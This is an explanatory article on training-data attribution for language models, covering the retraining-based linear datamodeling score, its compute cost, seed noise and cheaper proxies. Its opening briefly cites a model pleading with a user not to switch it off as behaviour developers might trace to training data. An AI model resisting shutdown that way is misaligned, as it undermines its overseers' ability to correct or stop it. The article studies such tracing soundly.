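# The cost of retraining as ground truth for training-data attribution, and its cheaper substitutes for large language models

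## Attribution scores and the retraining test they are judged by

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. A large language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large amount of text well. The weights do not record which documents produced which ability. If the model repeats a false claim, or pleads with a user not to switch it off, a developer may want to know which training texts led to that behaviour. Attribution methods estimate this by giving each training example an attribution score for that output. Developers use the scores to find mislabelled or harmful data, to choose training data, and to study how a model generalises.

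The output must also be a number. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a chosen completion after a chosen prompt. Other researchers use the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The text under examination is called the query, and the model whose behaviour is being explained is called the target model.

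An attribution score predicts how a given model output would change if someone altered the training data and retrained the model, which normally doesn't happen. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) motivate attribution by asking how the model's behaviour would change if data points were added to or removed from the training set. The change measured after actually retraining is the retraining ground truth.

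A document with a high attribution score does not necessarily support the model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) looked for the training passages behind an eight-billion-parameter model's factual answers. BM25, a classical search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, was better than their attribution method at finding passages that contain the fact. Their method was better at finding passages that push the model towards the answer, but many of those only reinforced general expectations about names or the type of relation.

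### Removing, reweighting, replacing

"If the data changed" can mean several things. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates three changes that a developer might make. Here, $f(\theta)$ is the output of a model with trained weights $\theta$.

- Removing an example $z$ gives the change $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, where $\theta_{-z}$ are the weights after training without $z$.
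- Reweighting $z$ means counting its loss with weight $1+\varepsilon$ in place of 1. The quantity of interest is the slope $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$, the rate at which the output moves when $z$ counts for a tiny bit more.
- Replacing part of the mixture, say swapping some web text for computer code, gives $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the old and new proportions of the sources.

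Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one of these does not justify a claim about another. Removal and reweighting are easy to confuse because removal is reweighting carried to $\varepsilon = -1$. But a slope measured at $\varepsilon = 0$ predicts the effect of removal only if the output changes almost linearly over that whole distance. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made this extrapolation and checked it. They used a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits, a simple model whose loss has a single lowest point. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects, removed each in turn and retrained the model without it. The predicted effects closely matched the measured ones. In neural networks the match is often poor, as *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022)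 documents, and that mismatch later led to the argument that influence estimates answer a different question.

Adding up the effects of single examples to estimate the effect of a mixture is even riskier. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point to the problem of duplicate examples in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Suppose fifty near-identical web pages state the same fact. Deleting any one of them probably changes nothing, so each page has a removal effect of about zero, and the fifty effects sum to about zero. But deleting all fifty may cause the model to lose the fact.

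Matlin and colleagues also describe a practical failure reported by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who scored a small language model's training documents for their contribution to toxic output. Dropping the top-scoring tenth of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting text in general. The document scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common function words or stray outlier tokens in harmless text. Scoring and suppressing individual tokens worked far better, at least on the same corpus.

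### The leave-one-out effect and subset retraining

The leave-one-out effect is the change in a model's output when one training example is removed and the model is trained again. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the basis of most attribution methods. It is hard to use as a yardstick because removing one example among millions changes the output very little, and two training runs on identical data already differ because the starting weights and the order of the data are random.

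Subset retraining makes a much larger change to the training data. The experimenter draws many random subsets of the data, each a fixed fraction of it (often half), trains a new model on each subset, and records each model's output on the query. With halves, each example is in about half of the subsets, so every run gives some information about every example.

The idea comes from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and fitted a simple formula to the results. The formula gives each training image one number and predicts the output of a model trained on a subset by adding up the numbers of the images in it, plus a constant. Despite the complexity of neural network training, these predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average measured output on new random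 subsets.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this procedure into an examination for other methods. Ilyas and colleagues had used retrained models to produce scores. Park and colleagues take scores from any source and use retrained models to grade them. Their grade is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For a query $q$, a method that gives training example $i$ the score $\tau_i(q)$, and random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of equal size,

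$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau, q) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(q;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

The first set contains the measured outputs of the models trained on each subset, and the second contains the predictions, each the sum of the scores of the examples in a subset. Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the rank order of the entries in two lists. A method's LDS is this correlation averaged over many queries.

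Suppose four training examples, A to D, have attribution scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 for some query. We train a separate model on each of four subsets of two examples and measure the log-probability it gives the query text. Rank 1 is the lowest value.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured log-probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.6 | 3 | −2.3 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 1 | −3.1 | 1 |
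| A, B | 0.8 | 4 | −1.6 | 4 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 2 | −2.0 | 3 |

The predicted ranks are 3, 1, 4, 2 and the measured ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3. The differences are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and their squares sum to 2. Spearman's formula for $M$ items without ties is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(M(M^2-1))$, which gives $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Predicting the order perfectly would give 1, and scores unrelated to the retraining results would give about 0. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the result, so a high LDS does not show that a method predicts the size of an effect correctly.

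### Why this test became the standard

Park and colleagues were dissatisfied with the alternatives to the LDS. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and visual resemblance between two images is weak evidence that one influenced how the model treats the other. Testing scores on a side task, such as finding mislabelled data, gives results that depend heavily on the task. The LDS needs no such task and works for any kind of data. It also suits the methods it is used to evaluate, since nearly all of them treat the importance of a group of training examples as the sum of its members' scores.

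In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) call Park and colleagues' metric standard and note that researchers have used it beyond supervised learning, the setting it was devised for. They define the measured output of a subset as the expected output over the randomness of training, approximated by averaging several runs on the same subset.

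Other retraining tests are still used alongside the LDS. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists two, correlation with leave-one-out effects and brittleness. Choe and colleagues use the brittleness test to check whether a method finds the most important examples. They remove the examples it ranks highest, retrain several times and measure how much the output changes. The LDS depends on the whole training set, so a method could score well on it while ranking its top ten examples badly.

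The LDS is also limited because it sums the scores of individual examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two quite different ways of responding to subsets can have the same individual scores. The LDS then cannot distinguish them, and it leaves out any joint effect of examples.

*Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of image generators, describes a problem with retraining on random halves of the data. In a collection of celebrity portraits, many attributes, such as eyeglasses, appear in over half of the pictures. A random half still contains plenty of examples of such an attribute, so the model's ability to draw it hardly changes. That ability may change sharply once enough examples are removed, but random halves never remove that many.

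### The methods under test

Nearly all the important attribution methods for language models start from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient.

The gradient dot product multiplies the gradients of a training example and the query, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A positive total means that a training step on the example lowers the loss on the query, and a negative total means the step raises it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). TracIn, by Garima and colleagues, sums these dot products over several checkpoints saved during training.

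Influence functions put a correction between the two gradients. The score is the query gradient times the inverse curvature times the training gradient,

$$\tau_m(q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_m,$$

where $H$, the curvature matrix or Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss bends as the weights move in each direction. In directions where it bends sharply, the rest of the data resists a change, and the inverse shrinks the example's effect accordingly. Practitioners add a constant to the diagonal of $H$, the damping, so that the matrix can be inverted. Damping also keeps the estimated change in weights small. Signs vary between papers; with the loss as output and the sign used here, a positive score marks an example that helps the model predict the query.

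For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is too large to write out, let alone invert, and the better-known methods differ mainly in how they work around this problem.

- EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to models of up to 52 billion weights, treats each layer of the network separately. It builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output, and then corrects the resulting estimates of how strongly the loss bends in each direction.
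- TRAK, from Park and colleagues, approximates the network by a simpler model for which attribution is well understood. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which compresses it to a short list, and computes the curvature from the short lists.
- LoGRA, from Choe and colleagues, compresses the signals entering a layer and the gradients coming back separately, so that the full gradient never has to exist in memory. The short versions go to disk, ready for any later query.
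- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, also stores compressed gradients. It first rescales each weight's entry by its typical size during training, plays down components common to all queries of the same form, and brings every gradient to the same length so that a few outlying documents do not top every list.

Representation similarity ranks training texts by how closely the network's internal activations on them resemble its activations on the query, and needs no gradients. Cheng and colleagues object that the method lacks a clear link to the counterfactual, because removing a text that resembles the query may not change the answer.

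In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran most of these through the same test. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text, using 100 random halves of the data and averaging over five models per half.

| Method | LDS in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 |
| LoGRA | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.26 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 |
| Representation similarity | 0.01 |

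The gradient dot product and LoGRA used compressed gradients of the same size here, so the gap between 0.06 and 0.31 fairly measures what the curvature correction adds. Representation similarity did barely better than chance, which supports the objection of Cheng and colleagues. Even the best of the five methods leaves most of the variation in the retrained models' order unexplained.

The test itself allows scores above that ceiling. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) continued training an already trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and graded methods against 400 retrained models. EK-FAC reached 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and approximates the effect of the data within each, reached 0.39. MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of the training run, reached 0.98. The LDS sums MAGIC's scores too, so in that setting the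 assumption of additivity lowered the result very little, and the other methods' low scores came from their approximations.

EK-FAC's two LDS scores, 0.39 and 0.26, come from different training set-ups, and an LDS is hard to interpret without knowing the model, data and subsets used. Both teams worked with GPT-2, a 2019 model, because retraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive.

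## What retraining on data subsets costs

The cost of the subset test is a product of four numbers,

$$C_{\text{test}} = M \times K \times \alpha \times C_{\text{full}},$$

where $M$ is the number of random subsets, $K$ the number of models trained on each, $\alpha$ the fraction of the data in a subset, and $C_{\text{full}}$ the cost of training the model once on everything. The fraction enters because a run that makes the same number of passes over half the text takes half as many steps.

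Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on each of 100 random halves of the training data to average out chance differences between runs. Each of the 500 runs was half the length of a full training run, so together they took as much compute as 250 full runs. Grading attribution scores for a model this way therefore takes about 250 times the compute used to train the model.

### From GPT-2 to Claude

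As a rule of thumb, $C_{\text{full}}$ is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per weight, and computing the gradient takes about four more.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2 models of 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. By the rule, one run takes $6 \times 1.24\times10^{8} \times 2.5\times10^{9} \approx 1.9\times10^{18}$ operations, and 250 runs take about $4.7\times10^{20}$. Each run lasted about 9.8 hours, so all 250 would occupy one of their machines for roughly 100 days. Li and colleagues used a smaller corpus of 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 119 million tokens, so each pass over it takes about a twentieth as much computation.

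Olmo 3 is a good larger test case because its developers publish their training details. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 6.1 trillion training tokens for the version with 32 billion weights. The rule gives about $1.2\times10^{24}$ operations for one run and $2.9\times10^{26}$ for the subset test. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At \$2 per chip-hour, one run would cost \$2.75 million. The 250 runs of the subset test would cost about \$690 million and take 38 years on the same cluster. The dollar and time figures include the fine-tuning after pretraining, but pretraining took most of the chip-hours.

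Frontier developers rarely publish how much compute they use. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning after pretraining, and many of the models used considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations are reasonable round numbers for training a current large model.

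| Target model | One full run (operations) | Subset test (operations) | Subset test at Olmo 3's price per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 2.5 billion tokens | $1.9\times10^{18}$ | $4.7\times10^{20}$ | \$1,100 |
| Olmo 3 32B, 6.1 trillion tokens | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | $2.9\times10^{26}$ | \$690 million |
| A run of $10^{25}$ operations | $10^{25}$ | $2.5\times10^{27}$ | \$5.9 billion |
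| A run of $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ | $2.5\times10^{28}$ | \$59 billion |

Testing a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations would take as much compute as training 25 models at the upper limit Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models.

The rule's operation counts are roughly proportional to measured GPU-hours across runs of very different sizes. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the mixture of training data, reports 0.2 GPU-hours for its smallest run (30 million weights, one billion tokens) and 1,700 for its largest (4 billion weights, 80 billion tokens). The rule assigns the largest run more than ten thousand times as many operations as the smallest, but the result for every run is between 0.8 and 1.1 × $10^{18}$ operations per GPU-hour. For Olmo 3 it is 0.85 × $10^{18}$.

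It is less reliable for very small models and across different hardware. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) measured 320 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips for a model of 14 million weights and 350 for one of 31 million, so more than doubling the weights raised the hours by only about a tenth. Speck and Shepard's machines got through about a fifth as many operations per hour as the ones in *LinMix*, so the first price in the table may well be several times too low, though that hardly matters for a bill of a few thousand dollars.

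The same measurements show that the subset test takes a lot of compute even for small models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* reports 5,700 A100-hours for a model with one billion weights. The subset test for that model would need about 1.4 million A100-hours, roughly the number of H100-hours used for Olmo 3 32B, though H100s are faster. The formula also leaves out preliminary work and failed jobs. The experiments reported in *LinMix* used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used about 51,000 when these were included.

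### Why one set of models serves every query and every example

The 500 training runs, which together take 250 times the compute of one full run, only have to be done once. The experimenter keeps the weights of all 500 models, which for GPT-2 small fill about 250 gigabytes. To examine a new query, the experimenter runs the stored models on the new text and records their outputs, with no retraining. A new attribution method can be graded against the outputs already recorded.

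The same 100 models can be used to estimate the effect of every training example. Each example's estimated effect is the difference in average output between the 50 or so models trained with it and the rest. The other examples vary at random between the two groups, so their effects roughly cancel.

A leave-one-out run can't be reused this way, because it measures the effect of removing only one example. With $N$ examples and $K$ seeds, the total compute is about $N \times K \times C_{\text{full}}$. For the 232,585 sequences of Li and colleagues and five seeds, that is 1.16 million full training runs, over 4,600 times the compute of their subset protocol.

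Researchers measure the effects of single examples only for a handful of examples or on tiny tasks. Li and colleagues ran a leave-one-out check on a task with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and trained with 50 seeds for each, which took 2,500 runs. Covering all 1,024 examples would have taken over 51,000 runs.

Speck and Shepard measured the effect of single passages in pretraining from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. They tested two fluent passages and one string of random characters with eight seeds each, and trained a model without any replacement for each seed. The four runs for each seed had bit-identical weights until step 200. Testing these three passages took 32 runs and over 300 machine-hours. Fifty steps after the replacement, models that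 had seen one of the fluent passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, for all eight seeds. By the last step, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. Even a well-controlled leave-one-out measurement may therefore detect no effect at the end of training, and a developer with a million documents to examine would need a million such measurements.

### Counterfactual memorization

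Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried out subset retraining on language models at a larger scale than most. They wanted to separate two things that a model may appear to have memorized: phrases that occur all over the web, and details that it could have learned only from one particular document. They defined the memorization of a document $x$ as

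$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[A(S, x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[A(S, x)\big],$$

where $A(S,x)$ is the accuracy with which a model trained on subset $S$ predicts the successive tokens of $x$. The first average runs over subsets that contain the document and the second over subsets that lack it.

They used news articles (RealNews), web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. From each collection they took the first $2^{21}$ documents, about 2.1 million, and trained 400 models of about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents. In the cost formula, $M = 400$, $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, which comes to 100 full trainings per collection and 300 in all. About 100 models trained on each document, and about 300 did not.

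Documents with unusual formatting scored highest. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens correctly 65 percentage points more often than models trained without it. Reports of particular events scored in the middle. Templated texts, such as automatic notices about new stock options, scored about 0.04, because a model trained without one such notice has usually been trained on many others.

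Zhang and colleagues then used the same models, with no further training, to measure how much each training document affected accuracy on other texts. For most held-out articles, no single document had a noticeable effect. The strongest pairs were near-copies, such as one article stored under two versions of its web address, and below an effect of 0.02 they found no visible relation between the two texts. They also applied the models to 24,576 passages written by Grover-Mega, a separate model with 1.5 billion weights.

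They tested whether 400 models were enough by splitting them into separate groups and checking whether each group ranked the documents by memorization in the same order. Rankings from groups of six models varied a good deal, but with about 96 or more models per group, the rank correlation between groups was close to 1. This is encouraging, but it concerns a document's effect on the model's accuracy on that same document, which is usually much larger than its effect on other texts. Ranking the weak effects of two million documents on one query is harder, and 400 models are far from enough for it.

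Each model went over its quarter of the data 60 times and began to overfit around the fifth pass, when its accuracy on new text started to fall. Memorization grew steadily with the number of passes. Developers of large models make far fewer passes over their data, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for a model trained the usual way.

### Attributing groups of examples

Evaluating an attribution method's scores takes far fewer retrained models than producing scores by retraining alone. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough for the linear datamodeling score. Fitting one number per training example to the results of retraining, as Ilyas and colleagues did with 300,000 image classifiers, may take tens or hundreds of thousands of models. At the cost of training Olmo 3, even 10,000 runs on half the data would cost about \$14 billion.

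Sorting the training data into groups, by topic or by source for example, leaves fewer effects to fit. With 24 groups, an additive formula needs only 24 effects and a constant, which a few hundred training runs will determine. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses 8, 12 or 24 groups. Its largest experiment used 24 groups and a puzzle that chains several arithmetic steps. The experimenters trained a small transformer (the standard architecture of language models) from scratch on each of 512 or 1,024 sampled subsets, out of $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, possible subsets.

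With very few groups, one can retrain on every combination of them. Eight groups have 256 combinations, and the same paper reports retraining a simple model on all of them. This gives the exact Shapley value of each group, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the groups can be added. The number of combinations doubles with each additional group. Quirke and colleagues point out that exact Shapley values for single examples would take $2^{N}$ runs for $N$ examples, which is infeasible for even a tiny dataset.

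*LinMix* attributes results to 24 or 288 domains of text by training 1,024 or 2,048 small models, each with at most 100 million weights. Training 1,024 models of the largest size took 1,800 GPU-hours, about as much as one training run of the 4-billion-weight model whose data mixture the method was meant to improve.

Grouping documents hides the effects of individual ones. A developer who learns that the forum posts made a model rude still doesn't know which posts did it. Effects between groups can also be strong enough to break the additive formula. In the 24-group puzzle, several groups taught the same arithmetic step, so removing one did no harm as long as another remained, while groups that taught different steps were useful only together. The additive formula had a normalised prediction error of 0.69 after 512 subsets, where 1 is roughly the error from always guessing the average. Doubling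 the number of subsets only reduced the error to 0.67, so more retraining would not have fixed the additive scores. A formula that allows for joint effects reached 0.15 with 512 subsets and 0.09 with 1,024.

The puzzle's designers deliberately built in those interactions, and ordinary data may have weaker ones. When the same team fine-tuned a news-topic classifier, simpler formulas matched or beat theirs at many budgets. They also list the cost of retraining as a remaining limitation. Grouping does not reduce the cost of each run, which is still $\alpha \times C_{\text{full}}$.

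### Using fewer subsets

The cost is proportional to $M$. Training one model on each of twenty subsets, each with half the data, would cost as much as ten full trainings, or \$27.5 million for Olmo 3.

Retraining on fewer subsets makes the score less precise. The rank correlation between two unrelated lists of $M$ items has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, which is 0.10 for 100 subsets and 0.23 for 20. Twenty subsets are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a useless method from one with a true score of 0.3 on a single query.

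Averaging over many queries only partly reduces the noise, because every query is measured on the same subsets and an unrepresentative sample of subsets can shift all the scores together. Li and colleagues report margins of about ±0.012 on their scores, but they resampled their 487 queries, so these margins do not fully reflect the variation from the choice of 100 subsets. Quirke and colleagues instead resampled their 400 retrained models and found margins of ±0.015 for the influence-function method EK-FAC and ±0.039 for SOURCE, on 50 queries. Comparing two methods that differ by a few hundredths therefore takes hundreds of subsets, though fewer are enough to rule out a worthless method.

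### A model trained on half the data

The subset test never trains the target model, however many runs it uses. It measures how examples affect models trained on half as much text, and those effects can differ from the effects in the model the developer deploys.

Suppose that either of two pages is enough to teach a model a fact, so removing one from the full data changes nothing. A random half of the data that contains the first page lacks the second about half the time, and in those runs the model learns the fact only because of the first page. The subset test therefore assigns the first page a sizeable effect that it does not have in the target model. The discrepancy shrinks with more copies, since a random subset holding a fraction $\alpha$ of the data lacks all $n$ other copies with probability of about $(1-\alpha)^n$. For three other copies, that is 42% when the subset holds a quarter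 of the data, 12.5% when it holds half, and 0.1% when it holds nine tenths. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in their quarter-size subsets. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, memorization fell as the number of copies rose (correlation −0.39).

Retraining on 90% subsets would bring the models closer to the target model, but it would take more compute. Each run trains on more data, and each example is missing from only a tenth of the runs, which makes its effect harder to estimate. If the outputs are equally noisy at both sizes, the variance of the difference between runs with and without an example is proportional to $1/(M\alpha(1-\alpha))$. The compute needed for a fixed precision is therefore proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)$. Going from 50% to 90% subsets multiplies it by five, from 250 full trainings to 1,250. Using 25% subsets, as Zhang and colleagues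 did, reduces it by a third. Leave-one-out retraining is the extreme case, since its models are closest to the target model and it needs the most compute.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis of Grover-Mega makes an even less direct comparison. The subset models had less than a tenth of Grover-Mega's weights and trained on a quarter of 2.1 million documents, while Grover-Mega had trained on the full news collection. Zhang and colleagues warn that they may have missed influential documents outside their sample.

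### What to do when retraining is impossible

Li and colleagues call repeated subset retraining infeasible for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights. They instead judge their method by the effect of one extra training step. Bergson, an open-source attribution library by Quirke and colleagues, has one built-in test for models that people can afford to retrain and another for models they can't.

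When retraining is feasible, the library's command computes the linear datamodeling score over hundreds of retraining runs. Otherwise, the library supplies a set of invented facts, along with the program that generates them, and checks whether an attribution method can find the training texts that logically imply a given fact. It reports recall@$k$, the share of the right texts that rank in the top $k$, and the mean reciprocal rank, the average over queries of one divided by the position of the first right text. For example, if the first right text comes first, second and tenth for three queries, the mean reciprocal rank is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.53$.

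The retrieval test needs no retraining on subsets, and the source of each invented fact is known. But it rewards finding the text that contains the answer, which may not be the text that influenced the model. A plain search formula such as BM25, which beat the attribution method of Chang and colleagues at finding stated facts, might therefore do well on it. Quirke and colleagues call the test a proxy, and it is a weak one. A method that fails it is suspect, but passing is little evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing data.

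Because of the same difficulty, they recommend the method closest to MAGIC's full differentiation that the user's time and hardware allow. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from during training, though, and many open models are released only as final weights. For those models, users can apply either method only to fine-tuning they do themselves. The recommendation is based on the ranking that Quirke and colleagues measured with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, and it assumes that the ranking holds for models thousands of times larger.

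One of their case studies uses a check that takes less compute but still involves retraining. They fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity text, and used MAGIC to score how much each token contributed to the model's results on a biosecurity exam. Then they retrained twice, once without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and once without a random 10%. Loss on the exam rose by 0.062 without the highest-scoring tokens and by 0.003 without the random ones. The two runs show that the highest-scoring tokens matter far more than random ones, but they don't test the order of the other 90%.

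## How random variation between training runs raises the number of runs

Two copies of a model trained on the same data answer a query slightly differently. The starting weights are random, and the training program shuffles the texts before dividing them into batches, the groups of texts the model learns from at each step. Many models also train with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at every step. The random seed, a number that starts the random number generator, determines these choices, so a new seed gives a new model. This variation, called seed noise, is why the cost formula includes the factor $K$.

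A new seed changes every starting weight and every batch, whereas removing one example from a million alters one batch in each pass over the data. Suppose an output varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and removing an example shifts its average by $\delta$. To detect the shift four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about $16(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs with the example and as many without it. That is 16 runs of each kind if the shift is as large as $\sigma$, and 160,000 if it is a hundredth of $\sigma$.

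Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, used training sets small enough to leave out each image in turn: 150 images of handwritten digits and 500 small photographs. For each version of the data they collected 50 models, the last five checkpoints from each of ten random starts. They then tested whether the average effect of each training image on each test image differed from zero.

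The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When all runs started from the same weights and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49, so the starting weights contributed more noise than the batches. A correct test's p-values would average 0.5 if no image had any effect. The photographs' average was higher than that, so this test is probably too cautious, and its p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as probabilities.

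Noise also grew with model complexity. When only the batches varied, the average p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 in a two-layer network to 0.37 in a three-layer one and 0.79 in a vision transformer. That is discouraging for language models, although even the transformer, with about 600,000 trainable weights, was far smaller than they are. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs whose effects were consistent across seeds, and recommend using and evaluating attribution only on such pairs.

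### How noise caps the score

Seed noise lowers the score of even a perfect attribution method. Vary and colleagues separate two variances in the subset test. The signal variance $\sigma_F^2$ measures how much the expected output differs between subsets. The noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ measures how much the output differs between seeds on the same subset. With $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ and $K$ runs averaged per subset, the correlation that the experimenter observes is

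$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/K}}.$$

The noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. But it increases the variance of the outputs, which is in the denominator of the correlation.

If the signal variance is a quarter of the noise variance, $\lambda$ is 4. A perfect method then reaches a Pearson correlation of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with one seed per subset, $1/\sqrt{1.8} \approx 0.75$ with five and 0.91 with twenty. The LDS uses rank correlation, which lowers the first two caps to about 0.43 and 0.73 if scores and outputs are jointly normal. Adding subsets makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but doesn't raise the cap.

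An experimenter can estimate the cap by training on the same subsets twice with different seeds. The two sets of runs have an expected correlation of $1/(1+\lambda)$, and the cap for a single run is the square root of that. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to another problem, whether an open language model can show which parts of a prompt influenced a closed one. The study ran every model five times and found little noise. Correcting for it raised the median agreement between models only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explained little of their disagreement.

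Vary and colleagues measured $\lambda$ on three tasks. The last two columns apply their formula to a perfect method.

| Task | $\lambda$ | Cap with one seed | Cap with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-9) trained from random weights | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on a small Wikipedia corpus | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to match questions with answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

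The two language models started every run from the same pretrained weights, which removes one source of noise. A language model trained from scratch may have a noise level closer to the image classifier's, though the tasks differ in other ways too. If the GPT-2 models that Li and colleagues trained with five seeds per subset were about as noisy as the fine-tuned GPT-2 here, noise explains very little of the best method's low score of 0.39 in their comparison.

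### More seeds or more subsets

For a fixed number of runs, using more seeds per subset raises the cap on the correlation but leaves fewer subsets, which increases the correlation's random error. Vary and colleagues prove that with plain averaging, their bound on the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of runs, even when the runs are split well between seeds and subsets. By that bound, making the error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many runs.

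An alternative is to estimate the noise and subtract it, which needs at least two seeds per subset. Suppose the two-run averages have a variance of 3 across subsets, and the noise variance estimated from differences between runs on the same subset is 4. Averaging two runs leaves a noise variance of $4/2 = 2$, so the signal variance is $3 - 2 = 1$. If the observed correlation is 0.29, the corrected correlation is $0.29 \times \sqrt{3/1} \approx 0.50$. With this correction, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

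On the image classifier, the corrected score from two seeds was closer to the noise-free value than plain averaging over twenty seeds. Across all three tasks, two seeds per subset reproduced the usual five-seed score at the same accuracy, with two to five times fewer runs. If the same saving held for Olmo 3 32B, the price of its subset test would fall from \$690 million to between \$140 million and \$340 million. The correction is less reliable when noise is very high. The software of Vary and colleagues keeps the estimated signal variance at or above a quarter of the measured variance, so with two seeds the score is still too low when $\lambda$ exceeds 6.

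They also correct a smaller error that comes from using few subsets. Rank correlations computed on small samples are too low on average, by about 0.02 when the true score is 0.4 and there are 20 subsets. Averaging over thousands of queries reduces the random error but not this bias. On the image classifier, estimates from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

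The attribution scores are noisy too, because a method computes them from one trained model. Averaging the scores from several models usually raises the LDS, and Vary and colleagues could predict the LDS of a large group of models from as few as two. On GPT-2 their prediction was within 0.005 of the measured value.

Researchers rarely train larger models with several seeds. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, studied whether a short warm-up on artificial data improves models of 500 million to 7 billion weights. They trained each configuration once, except for two at 3 billion weights, which they repeated with three seeds. They call a gain stable if it exceeds its variation between checkpoints, but checkpoints of one run share a seed, so this comparison can't show how much the gain varies between seeds.

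### Runs that share a seed

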